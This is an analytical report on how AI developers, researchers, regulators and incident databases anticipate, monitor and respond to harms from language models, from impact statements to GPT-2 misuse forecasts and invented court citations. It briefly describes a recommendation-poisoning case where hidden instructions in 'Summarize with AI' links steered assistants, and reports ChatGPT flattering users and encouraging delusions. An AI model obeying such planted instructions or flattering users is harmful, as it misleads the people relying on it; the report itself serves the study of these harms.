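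The method covers only the harms that somebody lists, and a company may publish only some of the ratings. Khlaaf and colleagues, in defining the kinds of harm a language model might cause, mention a model that encourages suicide in a therapy setting or feeds addictive behaviour. OpenAI staff had named those harms in print months before the company released ChatGPT. The published sample of ratings covers three hazards, and neither of these is among them. Their omission makes sense in a paper about a code suggester, but it means that the paper does not show how likely OpenAI staff considered either harm.

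### Asking researchers to write impact statements

Many harms begin with a method that a researcher published years before any product used it. In 2020, NeurIPS tried to make researchers think about this by requiring statements of their work's broader impact, both positive and negative. Boyarskaya and colleagues read 35 of these statements, and *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected all 1,898 from the accepted papers.

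The average statement was 169 words long, or about seven sentences. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable". The conference allowed this for theoretical work, and a quarter of the theory papers did it, compared with 2% of papers on applications. The rule is understandable, since a mathematician who proves a theorem about learning may have no product in mind. It also excused some people working on the most general methods, which can end up with the most uses.

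Ashurst and colleagues also counted words, and found that the average statement used "positive" or a synonym 4.6 times and "negative" or a synonym 3.6 times. Words for strengths appeared about twice as often as words for limitations. This is a crude measure, particularly because the conference had asked for "positive and negative" consequences and some researchers may have repeated the phrase.

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the model from which the company later developed ChatGPT, had by far the longest statement, at 4,337 words. A careful team had plainly spent time on the statement, which dealt mainly with misuse, bias and energy use, but it did not discuss emotional dependence on a chatbot.

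Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 randomly chosen statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. A few were detailed, such as one that worked through the consequences for parole decisions. Others named a field where the work might be useful without explaining what it would do there. Some listed only benefits. Some researchers wrote that the consequences would depend on the application, which is true but leaves others to forecast them.

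Researchers had little reason to put more effort into their statements. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite a survey of 50 researchers, who tended to see the statement as a burden and mostly spent less than two hours on it. The conference said it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but that it might reject papers on ethical grounds. A researcher could therefore reasonably fear that a frank account of the dangers would hurt a paper's chances more than a bland one.

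In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist on which authors state whether their paper discusses potential negative effects. Ashurst and colleagues think that one year with little guidance was too short a trial to show what such statements could achieve, and they found some thoughtful ones. Neither study checked which of the predicted effects later occurred. Researchers could still do this, since the statements are public and dated.

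### Getting suggestions from a language model

People on a small team with similar backgrounds tend to think of similar harms. Several research groups have used language models to look for a wider range of harms, usually by having the models work through combinations that people would skip.

*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool built around a grid. The rows are people an AI system might affect, and the columns are ways the system might go wrong. For software that screens job applicants, the rows include the applicant, the applicant's family and the hiring manager, and the columns include rejecting a good candidate and accepting a bad one. Each cell becomes an unfinished story, such as one in which the software has wrongly judged an applicant unqualified. Crowd workers and GPT-3 then finish the story by explaining why that person may be harmed.

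The researchers tried this on five systems: four that screened job applications, loan applications, social media posts and workplace messages, and one that diagnosed disease. They collected 4,113 answers from 98 crowd workers and GPT-3, and judged only 7% to be nonsense or not really harms. Together, the crowd workers and GPT-3 found more kinds of harm than either did alone. For the system that looks for toxic language in workplace messages, the crowd workers named an average of 13.7 kinds of harm for each affected group, GPT-3 named 14.1, and the two combined named 19.2. Some of the gain may come simply from having twice as many answers.

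Nine professionals who work on responsible AI reviewed the results and said they found harms they would not have thought of themselves. They also pointed out that someone has to read all the results. The tool produced more than 800 answers per system, so a team that uses it to find harms would struggle to review them. All five systems give yes-or-no verdicts, which can be wrong in only two ways, whereas a chatbot can be wrong in far more. A conversation with a chatbot can also do harm over several weeks even if no single answer looks like a mistake.

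In *FARSIGHT*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to applications built on LLMs. They first interviewed ten people at Google who write prompts for them. None of the six without expertise in responsible AI said they usually considered harms while writing prompts. The tool, Farsight, therefore appears beside the window where the developer is typing. It shows news reports of failures in similar products and uses a language model to suggest uses, the people affected and the harms they might suffer. The developer can edit these suggestions.

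To test Farsight, the researchers had 42 Google employees list the possible harms of a tool that shortens emails, without help. Each participant then examined a second product using either Farsight, a simpler version of Farsight, or a written guide based on existing advice. Finally, they listed the possible harms of a tool that summarises articles, again without help. Those who had used Farsight named 2.4 more harms on average than at the start, and those who had used the simpler version named 3 more. The guide made almost no difference.

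At first, most participants asked how the model might fail. Farsight also led more of them to ask who would use the product and for what. It suggested, for example, that a human resources department might use a toxic-language detector on job applicants. This surprised several participants and led one to consider how such use might affect the company's efforts to hire a more diverse staff.

A longer list is better only if the added harms are worth including. Seven raters with experience in responsible AI, including four of the paper's authors, scored the harms for likelihood and severity without knowing which tool had produced them. The average scores did not change significantly. But agreement between the raters was only 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so their scores are weak evidence of the lists'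 quality.

This should also worry anyone who relies on hazard analysis, which combines the same two judgements. A team that discusses each hazard may do better than raters working alone. But until two separate teams rate the same product, nobody can know whether the difference between a 2B and a 2C comes from the hazard or the raters.

In *ExploreGen*, Herdel and colleagues started with uses rather than harms. They had GPT-4 list uses of facial recognition in 46 areas of life and sort them by risk under the EU's AI Act. Its list of 138 uses covered 96% of those the researchers had found in published studies, on a fairly generous definition of a match. It also included 16 uses for which they could find no research, such as identifying illegal loggers.

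They then asked 25 developers and compliance experts about the results. For 94.5% of the uses, most of the experts agreed with the model's risk class. That figure overstates the model's accuracy, because the experts saw its answer and reasons before giving their own, and they agreed only moderately among themselves. The developers, who did not see the risk classes, considered most of the uses only slightly or moderately risky for society, although the model had classed more than half as high-risk or prohibited.

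A model's suggestions may also consistently leave out some kinds of harm. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024) looked for such gaps. They gathered 91,930 news articles about AI from 266 outlets in 30 countries, and about a fifth mentioned harmful effects. They further trained two language models on those articles, had them suggest harms for AI systems described in the news, and compared the results with those of GPT-4 and another instruction-following model. They judged the suggestions for coherence, detail, relevance and plausibility. A small model trained on the news did about as well as GPT-4, and the models without that training missed some categories of harm.

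A company that asks a general chatbot for a list of risks should therefore not assume that the list is complete. But Allaham and Diakopoulos used news coverage to decide which categories of harm a model should find. A model trained on the news can do well on that measure by repeating what journalists already know, even if it misses the unreported harms that a company most needs to find.

These four studies measured whether readers found the suggestions realistic, varied or useful, but none compared its forecasts with later events. In a stricter test, researchers could give a description of ChatGPT to a model whose training ended before November 2022, then compare the harms it lists with those of the next four years. A current model would be unsuitable because its training data already includes accounts of those harms.

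### Asking the public

Companies could also ask the people who use their products what might go wrong. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States about an imaginary chatbot called Waso. The survey used 24 short scenarios, most of them based on reported incidents. In one, a user asks Waso for nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy, and Waso gives a recipe containing nuts. Some participants read only the situation and said what might go wrong. Others also read what did go wrong and said how likely it was.

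Of the participants who had to think of a failure themselves, 27.8% described poor or unsatisfactory output and 26.7% described invented facts. Very few mentioned malicious use, the way companies collect data, or uses the maker had not planned for. People noticed the faults they could see on their own screens. They also tended to consider physical injury less likely than other harms.

Some participants did not recognise a possible harm in their own lives. One, explaining why they thought well of AI, wrote that it had cured psychological problems, helped to choose nutritional supplements and provided companionship and emotional support. The benefits may well have been real, but Li and colleagues saw signs of risky use in the same account. A company that asked only its satisfied customers about dangers might miss this risk.

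Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing predictions against real events, because its scenarios came from real incidents. However, it does not measure foresight, because the incidents had already happened when the survey took place in August 2025. Since 93% of the participants had used generative AI, many were probably describing failures they had experienced or read about. Most scenarios also asked people to imagine themselves as the user, which may explain why so few thought of criminals.

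The researchers also had trouble with the category of unplanned uses. One of the eight experts who checked the scenarios thought of Waso as a general-purpose model and was "not fully sure when we can claim that a certain use case is 'unanticipated'". The maker of a general-purpose product can always say that it expected a particular use, or that nobody could have expected every use.

### What the largest developers test

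OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish two kinds of document about risk. A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company will look for and what it will do if it finds them. A system card, or model card, accompanies a new model and reports the tests the company ran on it.

The frameworks are mostly about catastrophes. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that can improve itself. It is meant to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The revision removed persuasion from the list and left it to other policies. In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy focused on weapons of mass destruction and AI that can do AI research. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers similar risks. In September 2025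 the company added harmful manipulation, but only where it could cause severe harm on a large scale.

The system cards cover a broader range of harms, including everyday ones. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, reports tests for forbidden content, flattery, invented facts and poor answers to health questions, as well as for weapons and hacking. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, covers bias, child safety and instructions hidden in web pages. Google's cards for its Gemini models report automated checks for content that breaks Google's rules. But the companies do not disclose in them how they divided money or staff time between tests for everyday harms and tests for catastrophes.

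The frameworks commit a company to stronger safeguards when its model crosses a threshold for help with weapons, but in 2025 they had no equivalent threshold for wrong doses or for users who become dependent on a chatbot. Tests for these everyday harms also tend to produce only an error rate on a fixed set of prompts. That is useful, but to estimate how many people will be harmed, a company also needs to know how often real users ask such questions and what they do with the answers.

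There are good reasons to put catastrophes first, since a company can correct a chatbot's bad advice about medicines after a few complaints but cannot undo an epidemic. However, hundreds of millions of users could encounter everyday harms this week, and OpenAI has since given these harms more weight. In May 2025 it said it would treat problems such as invented facts and deception as reasons to block a release. In October 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT became available, it added emotional reliance, and mental health emergencies other than suicide and self-harm, to its standard tests for new models.

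## Watching for harms after release

Because no forecast can cover everything, OpenAI follows a strategy it calls iterative deployment: it releases a system, watches how people use it, corrects what goes wrong and applies the lessons to the next system. This strategy is the main reply to the charge of poor foresight. It is reasonable in principle, because a company that finds and fixes problems quickly has less need to predict them.

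### The case for learning from users, and the objection

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected powerful AI to arrive suddenly, so it saw extreme caution with weak systems as the only way to practice for that moment. It at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of malicious use. OpenAI now expects a long series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks people can learn from each one how to make the next one safe. Gradual release also gives society time to adapt, and OpenAI concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

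In 2022, after nearly two years of giving outside developers access to GPT-3 and other models, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. For example, it had worried about political influence campaigns but found people using the models to promote dubious medical products. More planning before release might never have revealed this.

However, users bear much of the harm while the company learns. Mims (2023) wrote "We are the test subjects" in *For Chat-Based AI, We Are All Once Again Tech Companies' Guinea Pigs*. After the Nazi medical experiments and the Tuskegee syphilis study, bioethicists drew up rules to protect research subjects. Linnet Taylor argues in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that generative AI has no such formal check, and that current regulation makes individuals responsible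 for their own safety in an experiment others are running on them.

Some people become test subjects for a released system without using it. MITRE's *We're Not Done Yet* gives the example of partly self-driving cars that are still learning and injure pedestrians who don't know they are part of a test. For an LLM, the equivalent might be the customers of a company whose programmer accepted insecure code suggested by the model.

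A post from the Petrie-Flom Center (2015), a health law centre at Harvard, defends some experiments without consent. It describes public anger at Facebook for changing how much emotional content more than half a million users saw. The post argues that people object when a company compares versions A and B on its customers, but not when it gives everyone A on a hunch, even though that exposes more people to something untested. If OpenAI is going to change ChatGPT anyway, it is better to try the change on some users first.

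This defence works only if the company measures the right thing, since one that judges a trial by return visits may pick the most harmful version. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that users in OpenAI's trial preferred the flattering version of ChatGPT that the company withdrew in April 2025, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

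### Releasing in stages

A company can release a model to its staff first, then to invited testers, then to a small share of users and finally to everyone. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe how OpenAI prepared a 2025 update to GPT-4o, then its default model. Engineers built many versions and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. Some users compared these, and a team responsible for the chatbot's tone tried the favourite before the general release. For models that pose greater risks, OpenAI says it may restrict access to trusted users or keep the model in a controlled setting.

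Small trials are good at exposing common faults that appear quickly. But suppose an update seriously harms 1 user in 100,000, and the company tries it on 10,000 people. The trial has only about a 10% chance of including even one case, which staff would probably dismiss as a coincidence. At the same rate, the update would seriously harm 8,000 of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025.

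Slow harms are also hard to catch this way. When OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use it more, so this does not prove that heavy use caused the worse outcomes. But a trial lasting a few days could not have shown the pattern.

Companies can also keep testing after release, and those that build products on another company's model have particular reason to. Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, point out that a product's standing instructions, documents and filters can all change how safely the same model behaves. Working for Singapore's government technology agency, they tested two chatbots with 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 harder ones, and scored only the output a user would see. They recommend further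 tests at intervals after release and warn that a perfect score does not mean zero risk. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* adds that most evaluations rely on single prompts, although people increasingly use these products for long conversations.

### Software that reads conversations

ChatGPT users send far more messages than any staff could read, so OpenAI does most of its monitoring with software. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* describes classifiers, programs that sort text, images and audio into categories as they arrive and flag material that breaks the rules.

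Classifiers detect only the harms that developers build them to detect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The company had evidence of these problems on its own computers without knowing it.

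After August 2025, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of ChatGPT users and heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. With 800 million users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The figures do not show how many of these people ChatGPT had harmed, because some would have had these symptoms anyway and OpenAI had no earlier count for comparison.

Screening for rare problems also produces many false alarms. If 700 of a million users show signs of psychosis, a classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 630 people correctly and about 10,000 wrongly. Someone then has to read the flagged conversations, or the company has to respond to everyone flagged as if they were ill.

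Anthropic described a different approach, called Clio, in December 2024. A language model reads each conversation and records features such as its topic and language. Software then groups similar conversations. The model writes a title and summary for each group, with instructions to leave out personal details. It also arranges the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can browse. Analysts see a group only if it is large enough to conceal the individuals in it.

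Because nobody has to choose the categories beforehand, Clio can reveal uses that Anthropic did not expect. It helped the company find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. The requests looked harmless individually but formed an obvious pattern together.

Later systems look more directly for harm. In January 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations that looked for exchanges that might distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations were severe cases, but users tended to rate the risky conversations more favourably than others. OpenAI uses AI judges to review millions of conversations for faults in its models' behaviour. The judges found some faults that users had described and others that users appeared unable to notice. This is an advantage over waiting for complaints, though a language model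 used as a judge may share some blind spots with the model it is judging.

Clio protects privacy by hiding small groups of conversations, so it may miss a rare harm that appears only in those groups. A system that reviews each conversation separately can also miss damage that builds up over months. No such software can detect whether a parent gave a child the dose that a chatbot recommended. People who never use the product appear in its logs only if a user mentions them.

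### Reviewers and complaints

Human reviewers handle some of the most dangerous cases. When OpenAI's software detects a user who is planning to harm others, it sends the conversation to a small team that can ban the account, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*. The team may refer an imminent threat to the police. When OpenAI announced this in August 2025, it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

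Human reviewers can understand jokes and fiction that a classifier would misclassify, but a small team cannot read very much. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages.

Investigators do better against organised misuse. OpenAI reports in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that it banned a coordinated network of accounts, very likely based in Cambodia, that ran fake online personas and wrote messages to scam victims. Accounts that work together leave traces that investigators can follow, but a user who slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot has broken no rule, and there may be no account to ban.

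Cox (2026) reports in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that leaked documents show OpenAI pays people to read real prompts, some containing sensitive personal information, to improve its models. Under a ruling of Europe's top court, the company that collects the data has to tell users, according to Constantin (2026) in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*. Privacy is a good reason to limit the reading of chats in search of harm, but a weaker one for a company whose contractors already read them to improve the product.

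Users can report problems through a button beside the answer or by writing to the company. Some of OpenAI's first evidence that ChatGPT was encouraging delusions came in March 2025, in emails to Sam Altman and other leaders. The senders said that the chatbot understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe. Someone in that state is unlikely to report a problem, and a company that counts only complaints might classify such a message as praise.

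Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose letting members of the public report systems that they think have treated them badly. Analysts would pool the reports over time to look for patterns. Drug regulators do something similar with side effects, since one patient's rash proves little but 300 patients with the same rash are a reason to investigate.

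Such a scheme could cover people who are not customers, which a button inside the product cannot. But they would need to know that an AI system was involved. A rejected job applicant may not know that an LLM ranked the applications, and a patient whose records leak is unlikely to trace the leak to code that an LLM suggested. The number of reports would depend on publicity as well as on the amount of harm.

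### Incident databases

Outside the companies, three public collections try to record what goes wrong. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, drew on all three:

| Collection | Entries used | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 1,200 | Groups reports of the same event under one numbered incident, as registers of air accidents do |
| AIAAIC Repository | 1,478 | Records incidents and controversies, with the developer, the purpose of the system and the harm |
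| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | 7,027 | Gathers incidents and hazards from world news in near real time |

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database. Editors decide whether each report describes a harm or near miss involving an AI system, and whether it belongs to an incident already on file. This takes time but prevents a widely reported event from being counted as dozens of incidents.

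The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, automates far more of the work in its monitor. One entry, *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, describes how more than 50 companies hid instructions in websites' "Summarize with AI" buttons and in links, so that assistants would later favour their products. A model wrote the summary and the reasons for calling this an incident, which in the monitor's terms means that harm has occurred. The reasons are that Microsoft had tracked real attempts and that biased advice on health or money could affect people. But the entry identifies nobody who took bad advice as a result, so a stricter editor might have called it a hazard.

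All three collections depend heavily on news reports, which favour harms with a date, a victim and somebody to blame. Such reports cover a teenager's death or an invented court case, but not a million people each checking their facts a little less, or a family settling quietly with a company. The collections also define an incident differently, and the same event can appear in more than one, so adding their totals would exaggerate the number of separate events. None records how many people used a product safely, which is needed to calculate a rate of harm.

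### From first sign to correction

Nobody has published an average time between a harm and its correction, but the timing of some cases is known. In March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details to other users, and OpenAI took the service offline the same day to fix it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users. It had failed to catch the problem before launch and began withdrawing the update three days after release.

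OpenAI took much longer to respond to delusions and dependence. The strange emails arrived in March 2025. In August, OpenAI switched its default to a model that pushed back against delusional thinking, and in October it published estimates of how many users were affected. Adam Raine, a California teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, died in April. In August, after his parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

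Some of that delay came after the problem had been noticed. The study of heavy users, also published in March, led the researchers to suggest that ChatGPT prompt people to take a break during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some staff thought the study too small and poorly designed, and that the researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team. The company adopted the idea only months later, after reports of severe effects on users. Better monitoring would not have helped much, since the researchers had already found the problem and proposed a simple remedy.

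These cases suggest that companies correct sudden, obvious faults in days but take months to correct gradual ones. Iterative deployment is therefore a much better substitute for foresight when the harm is leaked payment details than when it is emotional dependence.

### What companies have to report

A regulator can compare incidents across companies only if it hears about them. The European Union's AI Act has two routes for this.

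Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities (artificialintelligenceact.eu). These include deaths, serious damage to health and major disruption of critical infrastructure (2B Advice, *Serious AI incidents*, 2025). The deadline ranges from 2 to 15 days, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The European Commission published a draft reporting form and guidance in September 2025.

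The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but it probably applies to few systems yet because the rules that classify and govern high-risk systems start later. Under *Article 113* of the Act, as amended in July 2026, those rules apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and national supervisory arrangements.

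The other route covers the most powerful general-purpose models, including those behind the leading chatbots, and has applied since August 2025. Their makers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets the deadline at 10 days after a company learns that its model was involved in a death, and 15 days for serious harm to physical or mental health. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the AI Office can now fine these companies up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a breach continues.

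California's law SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a much higher threshold. It requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single event. A smaller injury counts if it results from stolen model weights or from a developer's loss of control over a model. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, largely follows California's definitions but gives developers only 72 hours to report.

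OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both the Californian and the EU rules, adopts similar limits. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework defines systemic risk as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage from a single incident.

Applied to four typical harms, the rules would probably work like this:

| Harm | EU, powerful general models | EU, high-risk systems | California and New York |
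|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's wrong dose puts one child in hospital | Yes, if the model's maker learns of it | No, though medical device law might apply | No |
| A user dies by suicide after months of conversations | Yes, if the maker suspects a link | No | No |
| A hiring tool unlawfully rejects older applicants | Possibly, as a breach of fundamental rights | Yes, from December 2027 | No |
| A million users become slightly lonelier | No | No | No |

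The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, and three of them died. Even if ChatGPT caused all three deaths, California's law would probably not have required a report, because the deaths were separate events and far fewer than 50 people died. The European rules for general models fit everyday harms best, but a model's maker can only report harms it knows about. If the invented pharmacy chain builds its chatbot on OpenAI's model and settles with the child's parents, OpenAI may never hear about the case.

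Auditors could examine the monitoring itself. OpenAI has backed Californian bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. These measures would help with wrong doses or dependence only if the standards mention them.

### How organisations respond

Popchanovska and colleagues studied what happens after an incident becomes public. They took one news article for each of the 9,705 entries in the three collections and had a language model extract every response it described. The model found none in 2,803 articles, some of which did not describe an AI incident. It then sorted the rest, 6,893 entries in the end, into 32 kinds of response. The entries cover many kinds of AI, including facial recognition and video recommendations, so the results are only a rough guide to LLM applications.

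| Reported response | Share of sorted entries, by collection |
|---|---|
| A court, the police or a regulator acts | 34–45% |
| Somebody investigates the incident | 30–43% |
| The organisation restricts or withdraws the system | 20–25% |
| Somebody pays compensation, or the product loses access to a market | 13–16% |
| The organisation denies responsibility or avoids the issue | 3–4% |

The researchers started with an existing list of 23 kinds of safety measure, compiled from published frameworks. They had to add nine more to describe what they found, and 77% to 81% of the entries in each collection involved at least one of the nine. Some of the additions only divide an old category more finely. But the original list had no separate categories for lawsuits, regulators' orders, compensation or denial, because it consisted of measures that a company might plan for itself.

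News coverage also affects these shares, because lawsuits are public but an engineer may retrain a model without telling anyone outside the company. Denial is probably more common than the table shows, since a company that stays silent rarely gives journalists anything to report. Sorting the entries also takes judgement. When two people sorted the same 300 entries, they agreed on only about two-thirds of all the labels either of them used.

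Italy's response to the ChatGPT data leak of March 2023 shows several of these reactions together. The data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data and gave it 20 days to report the measures it had taken. OpenAI maintained that it complied with the law, but it blocked access in Italy, fixed several of the violations and restored the service that spring. Few entries contain such a complete sequence. Popchanovska and colleagues recorded only what the articles reported, and did not check whether companies carried out the measures they announced or whether those measures prevented further harm.

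## Writing tools: harms expected and harms observed

The first harm OpenAI tried to prevent in a writing model was misuse. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which could continue a prompt for a page or more, and withheld the full version because it feared people would mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. Harms from ordinary, well-meant writing got much less attention, and several have since appeared in courts, job markets and academic conferences.

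### The plan for GPT-2

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists four malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). It argues that a model would make fake content, which people had always had to write themselves, much cheaper to produce.

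OpenAI called its decision an experiment and admitted that other researchers could build a similar model. It first released a version 8% of the size of the full model, according to MIT Technology Review. It then released larger versions in May, August and November, so that researchers could study each one before the next appeared.

In November, OpenAI reported its partners' findings. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people rated the credibility of text from the full GPT-2 model at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest version and 6.07 for the one below that. A group at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism. OpenAI's own software detected about 95% of the full model's output, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. But after nine months the company had seen no strong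 evidence of misuse, only some talk of spam and phishing, and it released the full model.

The same fear led OpenAI to limit how much text outside developers could generate with GPT-3, because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that in a pilot study the limits had little effect on how often people broke the rules. OpenAI came to suspect that short posts drawing attention to misleading material were more dangerous than long articles. It had identified the risk of propaganda years earlier, but had partly misjudged how people would produce it. It had also stopped hundreds of people from misusing GPT-3, many for purposes it had not expected or had thought would be rare, such as the medical spam already mentioned and role-played racist fantasies.

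### What happened to the propaganda forecast

AI-written propaganda can persuade people. Josh Goldstein and colleagues tested this on more than 8,000 Americans in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024). Among people who read no article, 24.4% agreed with the propaganda's claims, compared with 47.4% of those who read real propaganda articles and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's versions.

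Propagandists have used language models too. In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Morgan Wack and colleagues studied a Russia-linked website that began using an OpenAI model in 2023 to rewrite other outlets' news with a political slant. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey found them about as persuasive as the earlier ones. OpenAI had predicted something close to this in 2019.

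The 2024 elections were the most widely expected test of these harms, and researchers found little sign of damage. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found no evidence that AI-enabled disinformation had measurably changed the result of the US presidential election, though it warned that there was little data on how such material affects voters. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI use in that year's elections worldwide and found no deceptive intent in half of them. They thought people could have made much of the deceptive material cheaply without AI. But most of those cases involved images, audio or video, and AI-written text is harder to notice.

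Campaigns have continued since then. The Decoder reported that a Russian operation aimed at Germany used ChatGPT to promote the far-right party AfD and research opposition activists, and that one linked to China flooded American political discussions with contradictory statements. OpenAI judged the Russian operation's reach to be limited. Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company announced further bans over influence operations, including a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister.

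OpenAI is a poor judge of total misuse because it sees only what people do with its own products. In October 2025, it described a likely Russian group that had returned after an earlier ban and was apparently using ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models. OpenAI also has an interest in reporting that its bans work.

The forecast was premature for GPT-2. Later models have caused the kind of harm it predicted but, on the evidence so far, less of it. OpenAI's precautions may explain some of the difference, as in Merton's self-defeating prediction, but capable models that anyone can download and run without supervision have been available since 2023. A better explanation is that writing was never the hard part of propaganda. Russia employed hundreds of people to write fake posts before the 2016 US election, and a propagandist with unlimited text still has to find readers who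 will believe it. These studies concern posts and articles, and a chatbot that argues with someone directly may be much more persuasive.

The prediction about spam and fraud has proved more accurate. The program AkiraBot used an OpenAI model to write a different advertisement for each website it contacted, which helped the messages get past spam filters. It reached 80,000 sites and went unnoticed for four months, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI helps spammers plaster 80000 sites with messages that bypassed filters*. Scammers also use ChatGPT to sound less foreign and more engaging. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network that approached American men in their 40s who worked in medicine by replying to their posts about golf. Spammers need only a few replies to a very large number of messages, so easily produced text helps them more than it helps propagandists.

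### Invented court cases

A legal citation follows a fixed pattern: the names of two parties, a volume number, an abbreviated title and a page. A language model can easily produce a citation that fits this pattern for a case no court decided. In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* that cited several such cases from ChatGPT, and the judge penalised them.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote at the time that the story would probably spread widely and "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake, but two years later he called this naive. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that courts around the world had issued an estimated 712 decisions about invented material by late December 2025, about 90% of them that year. The figure comes from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher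 in Paris. The database held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

The number may now be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and attributes the decline to better models and tools. Some of the decline may only reflect a delay in finding cases. Subtracting all the 2026 cases from the total leaves 944 from earlier years, about 230 more than the database held at the end of 2025, so Charlotin evidently keeps finding old decisions long after courts issue them. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow as well.

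Most of the cases involve people without lawyers, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. They are the least able to spot a false citation, and relying on one can hurt their case. In one entry in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, an Iowa appeals court refused to consider a self-represented person's arguments because no valid authority supported them. Legal professionals also rely on false citations. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Georgia overturned a lower court's order in a case where, according to Charlotin, both the prosecutor and the judge had relied on false material. A Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it rested on authorities that did not exist.

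Specialized legal software reduces hallucinations but does not eliminate them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in these tools, even though they retrieve real documents before the model answers.

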